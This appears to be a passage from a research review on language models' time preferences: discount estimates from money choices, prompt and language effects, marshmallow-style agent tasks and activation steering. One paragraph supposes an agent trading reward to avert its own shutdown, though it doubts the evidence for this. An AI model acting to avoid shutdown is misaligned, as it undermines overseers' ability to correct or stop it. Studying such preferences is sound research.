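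Newer models may really be more patient, but much of this reversal comes from the human benchmark. The table converts the estimates by Goli and Singh and by Rios-Sialer and colleagues into the weight on money six months away.

| Who answered | Estimate | Weight at six months |
|---|---|---|
| People, benchmark for GPT-4 in dollars | 4% to 30% per year | 0.88 to 0.98 |
| GPT-4, direct answer | 170% to 220% per year | 0.56 to 0.61 |
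| GPT-4, step by step | 120% to 150% per year | 0.63 to 0.67 |
| People, benchmark for the questionnaire | c = 0.013 per day | 0.30 |
| Small models, questionnaire | c = 0.0016 to 0.0041 per day | 0.57 to 0.77 |

The models' estimates overlap, but the two human benchmarks differ by a factor of about three, so GPT-4 looks impatient compared with the first and would look patient compared with the second. The conversion is rough because the studies used different amounts and fitted different curves.

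*Utility Engineering* (2025) examined the shape of language models' discount curves. Models chose between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, the study estimated the later amount that a model valued the same as $1,000 now. GPT-4o's answers closely fitted a hyperbolic curve but not a geometric one. Across models, the hyperbolic fit improved with scale. The main analysis left out models whose answers did not produce a consistent curve, so it does not measure how common consistent curves are.

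The paper concludes that larger models place considerable weight on future value, but the shape of a discount curve alone does not establish this. At 60 months, a hyperbolic curve with c = 1 per month gives a weight of 0.016, while a geometric curve with γ = 0.99 gives 0.55. The shape also doesn't show that a model would reverse its choice as time passes. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes a closer test, which moves both rewards into the distant future and checks whether the model switches to the larger one. Like the human experiments, it varies the delays but doesn't repeat the choice at a later time with the reward dates unchanged.

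Other studies ask models to choose on someone else's behalf. In *EconEvals* (2025), a model chooses for a user between $100 now and another sum after one month to five years. With a delay of one year, Claude 4.5 Sonnet accepted a lower return for waiting than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, and chose more consistently. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) inferred a discount factor from models' advice on saving and investing over a lifetime. The best fit was 1.034, which gives consumption 20 periods from now almost twice the weight of consumption now. The models may have been repeating cautious financial advice, so their recommendations to save more are weak evidence that they value the future more than the present.

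### How stable the answers are

The language of the question had a large effect on Goli and Singh's results. GPT-4 chose the later reward 29% of the time in Malay and 4.9% in Russian. It was somewhat more patient in languages such as German and Mandarin, which do not require a future tense, and some researchers have reported the same pattern in people. But the ranking of the languages differed considerably between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and it changed again when GPT-4 reasoned step by step.

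Reasoning before answering has no consistent effect on language models' patience. It made GPT-4 more patient, but Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that it made a model with 4 billion parameters less patient and one with 8 billion more patient.

In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether 12 models could follow an instruction to be future-oriented or present-oriented. They showed each model a list of eight choices between small sums, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks, and asked where it would first switch to the later payment. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 mini shifted their answers by nearly the maximum the list allowed. GPT-4o shifted in the wrong direction. Grok-3 and a Gemma model gave the same answer in every trial, while Llama 3.1 8B's answers to the same question varied from trial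 to trial, a difference that an average discount factor would not show.

More recent models do not always fit a discount function either. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models, including several that reason before answering, failed a basic check that the probability of waiting rises steadily with the extra payment and falls steadily with the delay. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) found more generally that measured preferences depend on the form of the question and the choice of model.

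Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models can use a deadline. They offered $20,000 in six months or at least $100,000 in ten years, and stated when the money was needed. With a deadline between one and five years away, only the smaller sum arrives in time. Qwen3-4B still chose the larger sum about half the time, mainly because of the order of the options. Without a deadline, the order had not affected its choice. Several frontier models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose correctly at least 95% of the time. A model that answers a money question consistently may therefore still be unable to reason about when a reward will arrive.

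### Answers and actions

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their behaviour implies. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the distinction to language models by comparing the principles they endorse with their decisions in concrete scenarios. Even a model's choice between two sums of money is close to a stated preference when nobody pays the money and the model has no use for it. Some studies of people find little or no correlation between measured time preferences and behaviour such as diet and exercise.

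A language model's answer to a question about money now or later may reflect interest rates, financial advice in its training data or the character described in the prompt, rather than any discounting the model applies to its own future. A model could recommend waiting a year for $150 and then skip a test that would save it an hour of work later, or it could give impatient answers and still complete a long project.

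Converting a monthly discount factor to an agent's time steps causes a further problem. The γ of 0.967 per month in the worked example would correspond to a total weight of about 1.3 million steps for an agent that acts once a minute. By the earlier calculation, such an agent would give up about 1.3 million steps of reward to avert an otherwise certain shutdown, but an answer about $150 is too little evidence to infer this.

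No published study appears to have fitted a discount function to a model's money answers and then tested it against the same model's behaviour in a multi-step task. Some experiments do measure waiting itself. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, adapted the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one treat now or wait for two. At each of 20 steps, the agent could claim a reward of 1 and stop, or continue towards a reward of 2 at the end. Across 84,540 runs of eight models, agents claimed early in 14,025, or 16.6%. (The paper gives 17.6%.)

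With geometric weights, an agent should wait if γ is above about 0.966 and otherwise claim at the first step. With either geometric or hyperbolic weights, if waiting is worthwhile at the start, it becomes more worthwhile as the larger reward approaches. But Bogdanov and colleagues report a claim rate of only 6.2% at the first step, so about two thirds of the early claims came after that step. Neither discount function explains those claims without some randomness or another influence on the agent's choices. Agents that gave up in the first six steps cited impulse in 42.6% of cases. Those that gave up in the last six cited it in only 16%, and more of them cited costs and benefits or fatigue.

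The character assigned to the model strongly affects whether it waits in this task. Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung (2026) ran the task 19,200 times with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, and the model waited until the end in 75.9% of runs. Telling it to act as a child instead of an adult multiplied the odds of claiming at each step by 66. When the researchers removed both the age and the attitude to sweets from the prompt, almost every agent waited. Requiring the agent to question itself before each decision raised the odds of claiming by 42%, whereas step-by-step reasoning had made GPT-4 more patient about money.

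Agents can also fail to prepare for the future for reasons other than discounting. *Ask Now, Use Later* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight frontier agents would ask a user about a preference that would matter only in a later session. By default, the agents scored at least 62 points below an agent that received the preference in advance, and prompting closed little of the gap. They may have failed to foresee the need rather than given it little weight. *STOCKTAKE* (2026) describes another possibility, that an agent in a business task may correctly diagnose a change in demand and still place the wrong order.

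*Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Mráz and Shenk, 2026) provides the closest link between planning and answers about money. Mráz and Shenk averaged Qwen3-32B's internal activations over long-term answers and over short-term answers. They then added the difference between the two averages to the model's activations, or subtracted it, while the model answered new questions. Without this change, a later payment had to be on average 2.67 times the immediate one for the model to choose it, over delays from an hour to ten years. A strong shift towards the long term lowered this multiple to 1.12, and an equally strong shift towards the short term raised it to 8.34.

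Pushing the model along the same direction also changed its results on a travel-planning benchmark. A moderate push towards the long term raised the share of common-sense checks that its itineraries passed. A push towards the short term lowered that share, as did a very strong push towards the long term, even though the latter had made the model's answers about money most patient. Mráz and Shenk caution that their direction may also capture abstraction or urgency, since long-term and short-term answers tend to differ in these too. Better itineraries are also not evidence of greater patience, because the benchmark does not involve giving up an early reward for a later one.
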